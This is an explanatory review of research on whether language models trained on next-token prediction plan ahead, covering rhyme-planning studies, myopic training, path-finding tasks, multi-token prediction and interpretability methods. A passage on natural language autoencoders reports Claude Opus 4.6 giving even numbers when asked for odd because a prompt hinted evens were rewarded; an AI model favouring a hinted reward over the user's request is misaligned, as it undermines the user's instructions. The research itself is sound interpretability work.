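# Whether language models trained on next-token prediction plan ahead, and what this means for reinforcement learning

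## Next-token prediction, planning and reinforcement learning explained

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text used for the next step. This procedure doesn't require the model to work out anything beyond the next token. Yet much of what these models write, such as a rhyming couplet, reads as if the early words were chosen with later ones in mind. One possible explanation is latent planning, in which the model has already settled on a later word in its internal calculations and favours words that lead up to it. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and which stage of training produces it. This disagreement affects a second one, about reinforcement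 learning, the stage in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers.

### How a transformer carries information forward

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and then revises that vector through a stack of layers. Researchers call the running vector at a token position its residual stream. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes it as a shared communication channel: each component of the network reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks, give the arithmetic of one layer, which in words is

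new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

where MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside each layer. Since layers only ever add, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the components below have written (leaving aside a rescaling step). After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

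The MLP works on each position separately. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions, and *Sightline* (2026) bases its theory on this fact. Each layer contains many attention heads. A head computes a "query" from the stream at the current position, and a "key" and a "value" from the stream at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values to the current stream. Heads cannot read from later positions (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024), so information moves only forwards through the text.

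This leaves a model two ways to write a rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses a couplet whose first line ends in "fright" and whose second ends in "night". The model could write most of the second line without regard to the rhyme, then use its attention heads near the end to retrieve information from "fright" and choose a word that rhymes. Or it could compute "night" as a candidate before the second line begins and make that candidate available to every later position. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so we can't determine from the text alone which one the model used.

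### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

Pre-training comes first and consumes most of the data. The model receives existing text, trillions of tokens of it for a large model, and at every position predicts the token that follows. The quantity that training reduces is the next-token loss:

loss = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the true token at position t and p is the probability the model assigned to it. The loss at that position is about 0.7 if the probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. After each batch of text, an optimiser slightly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that would have lowered the total loss.

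The condition after the vertical bar is the true preceding text, even where the model would have written something else. Training this way is called teacher forcing. Suppose the training text contains "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", and after "is" the model gives "a" a higher probability than "an". This error raises the loss at that position, but the model still predicts the next word from text that ends with the correct "an". Teacher forcing makes training efficient because the model can process every position of a passage in parallel. It also means that during pre-training the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

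The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not dependably answer questions. All later training is called post-training. Developers usually start with instruction tuning, which keeps the same loss but uses example requests with good answers as the text. Reinforcement learning (RL) tends to follow. In one common form, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward. In the form most relevant to the rest of this report, a program checks the answer, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution of a mathematics problem or by running the model's code against tests. Developers order and mix these post-training stages differently.

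RL with checked answers works roughly like this. The model writes several answers to the same problem. The checker gives each a reward, typically 1 or 0. The optimiser then makes the tokens of the better answers more probable and those of the worse answers less so. In its simplest form the update averages the following quantity over the sampled answers:

(r − b) × Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

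where x is the problem, y the answer the model wrote, r its reward, b a baseline such as the average reward for that problem, and ∇ the direction of change in the parameters that most increases what follows it. The log-probability is the one from pre-training. But the text is now the model's own, and a single verdict on the whole answer weights every token in it, so an early word that spoils the ending carries a cost it did not carry under teacher forcing. There is a less welcome consequence too. If every sampled answer to a problem fails, r equals b throughout and the update is zero. A model learns nothing directly from a problem it never solves.

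### What counts as planning

The everyday meaning of "planning" is too loose to test. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions. The first, called forward planning, is that the model must internally represent a token or concept beyond the next token, and that representation must cause the model to write it. The second is that the same representation must also cause the model to write a context that "licenses" the planned word, meaning words that prepare for it and fit it. This is called backward planning because the influence runs from the goal back to the steps before it.

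Their simplest test case illustrates both forward and backward planning. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an accountant". If a representation of "accountant" is already active at "is" and causes the model to write that word two tokens later, the model has planned forward. If the same representation also causes the model to choose "an" over "a", it has planned backward as well.

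Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use the same two terms but define them differently. In forward planning, the model creates representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later goal token. In backward planning, it uses those representations to generate the tokens in between. Neither definition requires the plan to work. They call planning successful when the early representations causally affect whether the goal appears and the intermediate tokens make it more likely. They call planning implicit when the representation is in the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) and explicit when the model writes the plan out. Implicit planning in this sense is what Hanna and Ameisen call latent planning.

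The two accounts mostly agree on what a full demonstration would look like, but they differ on borderline cases. For Maar and colleagues, it is enough that a model has settled on the sound "-ight" without choosing a word, because the sound is a "property" of the goal token. Hanna and Ameisen's wording requires a specific token or concept, although in their own work on couplets they also accept rhyme sounds as candidate plans. The accounts also use different tests for backward planning. Whether the words in between raise the probability of a rhyme can be measured, but whether they license it is harder to quantify, as Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge.

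Much of the earlier work used a weaker standard than either definition. Researchers inferred that a model was planning if they found a future word in its activations. Hanna and Ameisen object with the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. One could probably predict the "12" from the activations at "4", four steps earlier, because the sequence is fixed, even though the model only needs to add two each time.

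In their example about Texas, the early representation does cause the later word. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already hold "Austin" at the position of "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This meets the forward condition. But the next word is "is", which a model can predict without knowing the capital. Unless the "Austin" representation helps to produce "is", there is no backward planning. Fetching a fact before it is needed is a modest kind of foresight, but it does not show the model arranging its sentence around a goal, which is the stronger and more interesting claim.

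Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether models use the information that can be decoded from them. Following a design by Dong and colleagues, they gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They trained a small classifier to predict which of four common animals would appear, using the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It did well on Llama-3 8B, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. They then replaced the activations at that token, in all layers at once, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the decoded information had been determining the animal, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. Every model they tested did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and most of the time the animal did not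 change at all. The swap covered only one token position, so a plan stored elsewhere in the prompt could have survived it, but the result shows that the classifier's success can't be treated as evidence of a plan.

### Four ways of looking inside a model

A probe is a classifier, usually a simple linear one, that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. Ma and Rui warn that if attention at a line break in verse copies in the preceding rhyme word, a probe will find the rhyme at the line break even if no later computation reads it from there. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it may take a form the probe cannot detect. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing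 a probe with one trained on random labels, to check that its accuracy reflects the model and not the probe's capacity to memorise. They regard probing mainly as a source of hypotheses for causal tests.

Steering means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream and watching the output. To push a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", Maar and colleagues take the average activation at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", multiply the difference by 1.5, and add the result in one layer at one token. If the next line then ends in "rain", the activation at that token can control a rhyme the model writes many tokens later. This is causal evidence, which a probe cannot give. But Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector may disturb several features of the representation at once, or work through a pathway that does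 not correspond to a clean mechanism, and that a vector that works on one task or model may fail on another. Successful steering shows that a model responds to a plan someone has inserted, but further argument is needed to show that it makes such plans unprompted.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies an activation from the second run into the first, at a chosen layer and position. If the output moves towards the second prompt's answer, the model uses information held at that position. Ma and Rui use the term "planning-compatible representation" where a probe finds the coming rhyme much more easily than at other positions. They use "causally active planning site" only where patching in a state from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the verse. Because the patched activation comes from a real run, the test stays closer to the model's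 ordinary workings than adding a scaled-up vector does. A null result is harder to interpret, since networks often carry the same information along several routes and patching one leaves the others intact. A positive result shows that a position matters but can leave open what information it carries. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found positions in the middle layers where patching flipped the answer although probes recovered little about the count.

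Transcoders address that gap. The units inside an MLP are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input while keeping almost all of its own units at zero. The few active units, called features, tend to correspond to something a person can name, such as "accountant" or "end of a line of poetry". In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with features of this kind and calculated how strongly each feature affects the others. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the steps from prompt to output token. It can show a chain, such as "accountant" activating "say *an*", that probing or patching at a single spot would miss.

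Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce appears in the graph as an unexplained error term. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows which information moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give an example where this loses nearly everything of interest. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", the graph shows that the model writes "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but not that the model matched the second "Aunt" with the first. The substitute network may also reach the same output as the original model in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

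### The two disputes

The first dispute is whether models trained on next-token prediction plan at all, in the full sense that includes backward planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported that Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku had chosen "rabbit" as a rhyme for "grab it" before it began the line. Maar and colleagues studied 23 openly available models and concluded that implicit planning is universal, even in models with one billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models rarely plan several tokens ahead, even at 14 billion parameters. The studies disagree partly because they define planning differently and partly because they use different methods. Claude 3.5 Haiku and many of the other models had also been post-trained, so plans found in them may not have come from pre-training.

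The second dispute is about what RL adds to a base model. One view is that RL amplifies existing abilities, so the base model could already solve the problems given enough attempts, and RL makes it reliably solve them on the first. The other view is that RL creates abilities the base model lacked, which no realistic number of attempts would have revealed. Researchers measure success over repeated attempts with pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k samples. Hanna and Ameisen suggest a link between the two disputes. They conjecture that RL may put more pressure on a model to plan than teacher forcing does, because the model has to continue from its own words even when it has planned them badly.

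## Why training on one token at a time can reward planning, and where it does not

If reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a model to plan than pre-training does, it matters how much pressure pre-training already applies. Pre-training can encourage planning even though each prediction concerns a single token, because the optimiser lowers the summed loss over a whole passage, and a computation at one position can lower the loss at many later ones.

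### How a later loss reaches an earlier activation

Write ℓⱼ for the loss on the prediction at position j. The loss for a passage with n predictions is then

L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

Let hᵢ be the residual stream at position i, in one of the middle layers. To adjust the parameters that produce hᵢ, the optimiser works out how L would change if hᵢ changed slightly:

∂L/∂hᵢ = ∂ℓᵢ/∂hᵢ + Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂hᵢ (summing over every j > i)

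Losses at positions before i contribute nothing, because hᵢ cannot affect them. The first term on the right concerns the next token, and the terms in the sum concern later tokens. These later terms are generally not zero, because attention heads at position j read keys and values that the model computed from hᵢ. The gradient follows the same connections in reverse, from the loss at j to hᵢ.

In the couplet whose lines end in "fright" and "night", the token after the line break might be "The", and a representation of "night" at the line break doesn't help predict it. But if an attention head near the end of the second line reads from the line break, that representation would lower the loss on the final word, and the gradient from that loss would strengthen the representation.

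The loss falls just as much, however, if the head retrieves "fright" only when the rhyme is due and the remaining layers can find a rhyme from it. Computing early helps when the later position can't do the whole calculation itself. Each position has a fixed number of layers, so a hard calculation may fit only if earlier positions have done part of it.

### Preparation and by-products

Activations often contain information about later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two possible reasons. In pre-caching, the model computes features for use at later positions, even though they are irrelevant to the present token. The sum in the equation above can produce this. In breadcrumbs, the model computes features that help with the present token and also happen to be useful at later positions. The first term alone can produce this.

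Wu and colleagues devised myopic training to test whether a model computes features specifically to help with later tokens, or only reuses features that already help predict the next one, which they call breadcrumbs. In myopic training, attention heads still read from earlier positions, but the optimiser treats what they read as fixed, so no gradient from a later loss reaches an earlier activation. If a myopic model predicts as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough. They call any shortfall the myopia gap.

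The first experiment used a task that ought to require pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a switch. When the switch is off, the correct output is x. When the switch is on, which happens with probability p, the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers. The sine of the current number therefore helps only at later positions, but a small network can compute one sine per position much more easily than ten at once.

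The ordinary model learned to compute the sines one at a time. Probes found the sine of each number at that number's position after the first layer, but found the preceding sines there only after the second. With p at 0.3, the ordinary model's loss (divided by p) was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Even with p at 0.01, when any given sine has about a 90% chance of never being useful, the corresponding losses were 0.096 for the ordinary model and 1.10 for the myopic one.

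On English text the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a model without access to earlier tokens reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context. They also trained a model purely for the present token but gave it access to the ordinary model's past activations. It reached 3.26, so the ordinary model gave up very little accuracy on the present token to help with later ones.

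The gap may grow with model size. Wu and colleagues tested the Pythia family of open models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap widened steadily from 70 million upwards. But these models had already gone through ordinary pre-training, so the gap may partly reflect how much each had to unlearn. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar trend in models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, where the penalty was minimal at the smallest size and grew as size increased. The post gives no figures and warns against treating the experiments as strong evidence.

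Factors other than model size also affect the gap. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found a far larger gap, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for ordinary ones. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model, so simple syntax did not require pre-caching. Pre-caching did contribute to a feature that tracks a token's position in the story.

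They also identified a third reason why a model might compute something before it is useful. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a feature that helps at one position tends to appear at others where it has no use. They call this circuit sharing. Because of it, a feature that doesn't help predict the next token isn't necessarily preparation for a later one.

Their toy tasks show a limit of using myopic training to measure planning. In one, the model must first mark each token that follows an "A", then find the most common marked token. The marks are useless when the model makes them, and a two-layer myopic model can't learn the task. But the marks only record what has already appeared in the text. A myopia gap shows that later positions depend on earlier preparation, but that preparation may not involve predicting what comes next.

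Rofin and colleagues then examined Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. They deleted individual features and compared how this affected the next prediction and later ones. Separately, they trained linear maps that use the model's activations to predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next one. Features that mattered mostly for later predictions contributed less to these maps than features that mattered for the next token. The researchers take this as strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs and not from implicit planning. But these results are averages over ordinary text, so a plan that forms only at the occasional rhyme would barely affect them.

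n ordinary text, though, a plan that forms only at the occasional rhyme would barely affect such averages.

A representation can also be both a breadcrumb and a plan. In the "accountant" example, the early representation helps predict the next token, "an", so the first term of the equation rewards it, and myopic training would too. If the model then reuses it to write "accountant", it fits the description of a breadcrumb and is also a plan in the full sense. Hanna and Ameisen note that Wu and colleagues were concerned with representations that don't help with the next token. Evidence for breadcrumbs is therefore evidence against hidden preparation, but it doesn't rule out backward planning.

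### A plan that teacher forcing fails to teach

The loss can reward planning whenever the next token depends on a later one, but the model may still fail to learn to plan. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a simple task where this failure occurs. Several paths lead from a start node, and only one ends at the goal. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and the model must write out the correct path.

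Suppose one path runs 7 → 2 → 9 → 4 and another runs 7 → 5 → 1 → 8, with 7 as the start and 4 as the goal. The answer is 7, 2, 9, 4. The only hard choice is the first, between 2 and 5. An easy way to make it is to work backwards from the goal: 9 leads to 4, 2 leads to 9, and 7 leads to 2.

Teacher forcing gives the model an easier way to predict everything except that first choice. When the model has to predict 9, it has already been given the 2 from the training text, so it only needs to find the connection that begins with 2 and copy its other end. It can then predict 4 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

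Once the model has learned to copy, the losses on the later nodes fall almost to zero, and so do their gradients. The sum in the equation above then no longer pushes the activations at the start towards representing the rest of the path. The model now needs a plan only to reduce the loss on the first choice. That loss gives little guidance, because the model must get several steps right in a row to reach the answer, and with one wrong step it does no better than guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that if each of l steps has C candidate operations, training in effect has to search C^l combinations.

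Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The models fitted the training data perfectly on most shapes, but on new graphs they did about as well as picking a path at random. To check for the cheat, the researchers supplied a random first node. On graphs with up to ten paths, GPT-2 Large then followed that node's path to its end at least 99.7% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

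Two changes to the training confirmed the diagnosis. In the first, the model wrote the path in reverse, from goal to start, so that no step required foresight. In the second, called teacherless training, dummy tokens replaced the revealed part of the answer, which left nothing to copy. The results for GPT-2 Large show the share of new graphs it solved:

| Graph | Teacher forcing | Reversed path | Teacherless |
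|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

During teacherless training, the model learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, as one would expect if it was working back from the goal. But the method failed on the largest graphs, and smaller models trained from scratch solved almost none of them.

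On the path task, the model goes wrong at the first step because it never learned how to choose that step. This differs from the familiar problem of small errors accumulating as a model writes. A model with a 1% chance of error per token has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens, but it may still have learned a good plan, and a procedure that checks and retries could correct its errors.

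*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that models of this kind can represent a solution, so the failure comes from the training, not the architecture. Bachmann and Nagarajan speculate that a model trained on novels might likewise learn to resolve plots without learning to set them up, but they did not test this and acknowledge that the failure may not occur with ordinary text.

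One follow-up suggests that the task is unusually hard to learn through next-token training. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, made the path branch at every intermediate node, so that copying could no longer predict the later steps. Models trained only on the next token improved with more data and parameters on these graphs, whereas they had stayed at 50% on the original graphs. Teacher forcing can therefore teach some planning if enough tokens in the answer require it.

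### Training on several future tokens at once

Multi-token prediction changes the loss directly. At each position the model predicts the next k tokens from the same preceding text, usually through a separate output head for each:

loss at position t = −(1/k) × [log p₁(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) + … + log pₖ(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₜ)]

With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. With k = 2, the second head must predict the node after next without having the node in between as input, so it can't use the Clever Hans cheat. Its loss also helps train the layers that both heads share.

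Huang and colleagues found that this one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100% on graphs with two paths of five nodes, given 500,000 training examples. The model still wrote one token at a time when tested. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that the whole formula is true, accuracy rose from 10% to 87% with seven predicted tokens. On Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

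They also used a two-layer model and three-node paths to analyse how the extra head helps. Training the second head to predict the goal teaches the first layer to attend to the goal in the prompt. The second layer can then find the node that leads to it. Next-token training mixes the signals for these two steps, which makes them hard to learn together. Huang and colleagues found the same backward pattern of attention in an eight-layer model on larger graphs.

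Success also depends on the training data. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), two related methods scored lower on the path task than they had in earlier studies. The paper attributes the difference to training on a fixed set of 200,000 graphs, whereas the earlier studies generated new graphs for every batch.

Multi-token prediction is now common in large models. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. Developers use it partly for speed, since the extra prediction heads can draft tokens for the model to check in parallel. If researchers find plans inside a model trained this way, they can't attribute them to next-token prediction alone.

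The extra predictions have a cost. Teoh splits the error signal for an extra head into two parts:

p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

Here p is the head's early prediction of a token, q is the model's ordinary prediction of the same token once it has seen the text in between, and x is the token that actually occurred. The first part teaches the head to anticipate the model's later prediction. The second is mostly noise, because x is a single draw from many plausible continuations. It interferes with next-token learning more as models grow. Teoh removed the second part from the signal to the shared layers and got better next-token predictions at every size from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. *LightMTP* (2026) trains the model to predict a summary of its own future activations instead of individual future tokens. At sizes up to 1.5 billion parameters, this preserved performance on general language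 benchmarks, while the token-level methods did not.

### What pre-training never rewards

All these pre-training methods use text that already exists. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls such training "consequence-blind" because the model's predictions don't affect the text that follows. Under teacher forcing, the loss at a later position depends on the activations at an earlier one, but not on the probabilities the model predicted there.

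Suppose writers continue a passage with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time, and the text after B is much easier to predict. The best prediction is 60/40, which gives an average loss of 0.67. A model that gave A 10% and B 90% would raise its loss at that position to 1.42. Its loss on the later text would not fall, because A would still follow in 60% of the training passages.

Pre-training therefore rewards a model for anticipating what a writer will do, and never for steering the text to make it easier to continue. For example, a model gains nothing by ending a line with "day" instead of "month" because "day" has many rhymes and "month" has almost none. It may still favour "day" because poets do, and so reproduce the results of their planning. This argument is weaker when the training text includes the model's own earlier output, and it does not apply to reinforcement learning.

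## The case that models plan their rhymes in advance

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the lines that poets write, and many of those lines build up to a rhyme the poet had already chosen. A model can predict such lines well by working out the likely rhyme first. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024, does this in at least some poems. They had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

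### "Rabbit" at the line break

The researchers gave the model the words "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers computed an attribution graph backwards from the word "rabbit", using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and later layers.

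An important part of the graph ran through the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. If the model had improvised, the graph should have run mainly through the end of the second line, where features for the rhyme and the meaning would together favour "rabbit". Features active at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features at the newline for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et". These in turn activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features from the newline fed into features that raise the probability of writing "rabbit". The full graph also contained features for parts of words, such as the "ab" sound that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

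The presence of "habit" is informative because the word rhymes with "grab it" but has no particular connection with carrots. A "rabbit" feature could be active simply because the first line mentions a carrot.

To test whether these features affected how the line ended, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", which they had found in a different poem. They did this at one token position at a time and measured how likely the model was to end the line differently. The intervention had an effect only at the newline. If the added feature just made "green" more likely wherever it was present, intervening at other positions should have had an effect too.

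The "green" feature also responds to the word "green" in many other contexts, including when it is misspelled. The model therefore seems to plan using its ordinary representation of a word, rather than a separate one for words it will write later. This representation counts as a plan because it is active at the newline, before the word has appeared, and affects what the model writes next.

However, the position test covers a single poem. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that the published account also gives no figure for the steering strength. He did not find the same newline site in four small open models.

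### How the planned word shapes the line

The evidence so far shows only forward planning. To look for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues computed a second attribution graph, this time for the word "like" in "like a starving rabbit". It included the same "rabbit" features at the newline, which activated features that are usually active before comparisons such as "like a". Those features made "like" more probable.

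When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model switched to wording that suited "habit". Maar and colleagues give the resulting line as "His hunger was a powerful habit". Hunger can be a habit but can only be *like* a rabbit, so the choice between "like" and "a" depends on a noun that comes several tokens later. This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning, because one representation produces the final word and the words that prepare for it.

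Lindsey and colleagues then repeated their interventions at the newline and let the model rewrite the whole second line, drawing 500 samples for each experiment. The model changed the structure of the line to reach the new ending. This is harder to explain as a late substitution, which would leave the earlier words unchanged.

To test whether the effect extended beyond one couplet, they added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, the moon lit up "the path of a lone white rabbit". In a poem about books, adding "rabbit" produced pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit", where the verbs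 before the added word also suit the animal.

Neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with the first lines of these poems, so the inserted plan overrode the rhyme. The inserted word did not always fit well, and a poem about a bot named Claude ended with the bot trying "to be helpful and green". One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word, and the 70% may include near-synonyms.

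Like other steering experiments, the injection test doesn't show how often the model plans unprompted. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. Their results don't settle which, because a model could follow an inserted plan even in a poem it would otherwise have improvised.

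The method adds another selection effect. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published cases where the method worked. They call these cases existence proofs. The carrot couplet is therefore strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme and build a line around it, but poor evidence of how often it does.

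### Reading a plan as text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied the same couplet with a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Their method turns an activation into a written description, and the description back into an activation.

It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives the reasoning behind this round trip. Nobody knows in advance what an activation represents, so researchers can't grade a description directly. They can, however, measure how well another model recovers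 the activation from it. If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstructed one, training reduces

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The optimiser adjusts the reconstructor directly to lower this error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

A description can have a low reconstruction error without being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on text summaries written by another model, then penalised the verbaliser during reinforcement learning for drifting from that starting point. The reconstructions captured 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations after this initial training and 60 to 80% by the end of reinforcement learning.

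The description of Opus 4.6's activation at the newline after "grab it," repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, although the word had not yet appeared in the poem. It also included a possible ending, "For that is the habit of a rabbit", which contains both candidate rhymes, "habit" and "rabbit", that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

This is suggestive, but the verbaliser is a capable language model. If the activation encoded only the carrot, the sound of "grab it" and the fact that the text was a couplet, the verbaliser might work out "rabbit" on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could in principle infer things the activation does not contain.

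It also invents details. The description of the newline included "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that appears nowhere in the prompt. False claims of this kind stayed about equally common throughout training. General claims about a text's theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could only check claims about text the model had read, and had no comparable way to check claims about what it was going to write.

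They therefore tested the description by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting one result from the other gave a direction d, which they added to the model's activation at the newline:

h → h + α‖h‖ × d/‖d‖

Here α sets the strength of the change relative to the length of h. When α was 0.5 or higher, the model stopped ending the line in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. One of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

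Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a success rate of roughly half. Some lines partly broke down, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Even at strengths that removed "rabbit" altogether, fewer than 80% of the lines ended in either of the new words.

The edited description contained "mouse", so the added direction may have made the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it was planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this problem and describe another experiment that avoids it. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included an instruction showing that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model almost always gave an even one. They then edited the description at a single token so that it mentioned a penalty instead of a reward. Steering with the difference made the model give odd numbers more often. The edit changed only what would happen to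 even answers, so it is unlikely to have worked by promoting a particular number. This result supports the method in general, but it doesn't remove the doubt about the couplet.

The new line is also weak evidence of backward planning. It keeps "His hunger was like a" from the original, and the only change before the noun is the adjective. A mouse fits the comparison about as well as a rabbit, so the line needed little rearranging.

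A more demanding test replaced the whole activation at the newline with the one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most in a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when they used an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. This supports the original finding about the newline without depending on a transcoder. For Opus 4.6, the evidence is only that information at the newline can influence the rhyme. Both models are proprietary, so researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat either experiment in full.

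### Steering rhymes in open models

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method that anyone can apply to an open model. They tested whether 23 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, planned the sound of a rhyme. They used ten rhyme families, which are sets of words that rhyme with one another: -ing, -air, -ip, -oat, -ird, -ee, -ight, -ake, -ow and -it. For each family, another language model wrote 105 first lines of couplets. The researchers used 85 of these to compute steering vectors and kept the other 20 for testing.

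They steered from one family to another with the vector described above, 1.5 times the difference between the two families' average activations. They took both averages at the same layer and position, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. Averaging over many lines should cancel most of what is particular to each line and leave what the family has in common. They added the vector only at that position and let the model write the second line. For each model and pair of families, they kept the layer and position that worked best, so their results don't show the effect of a typical intervention.

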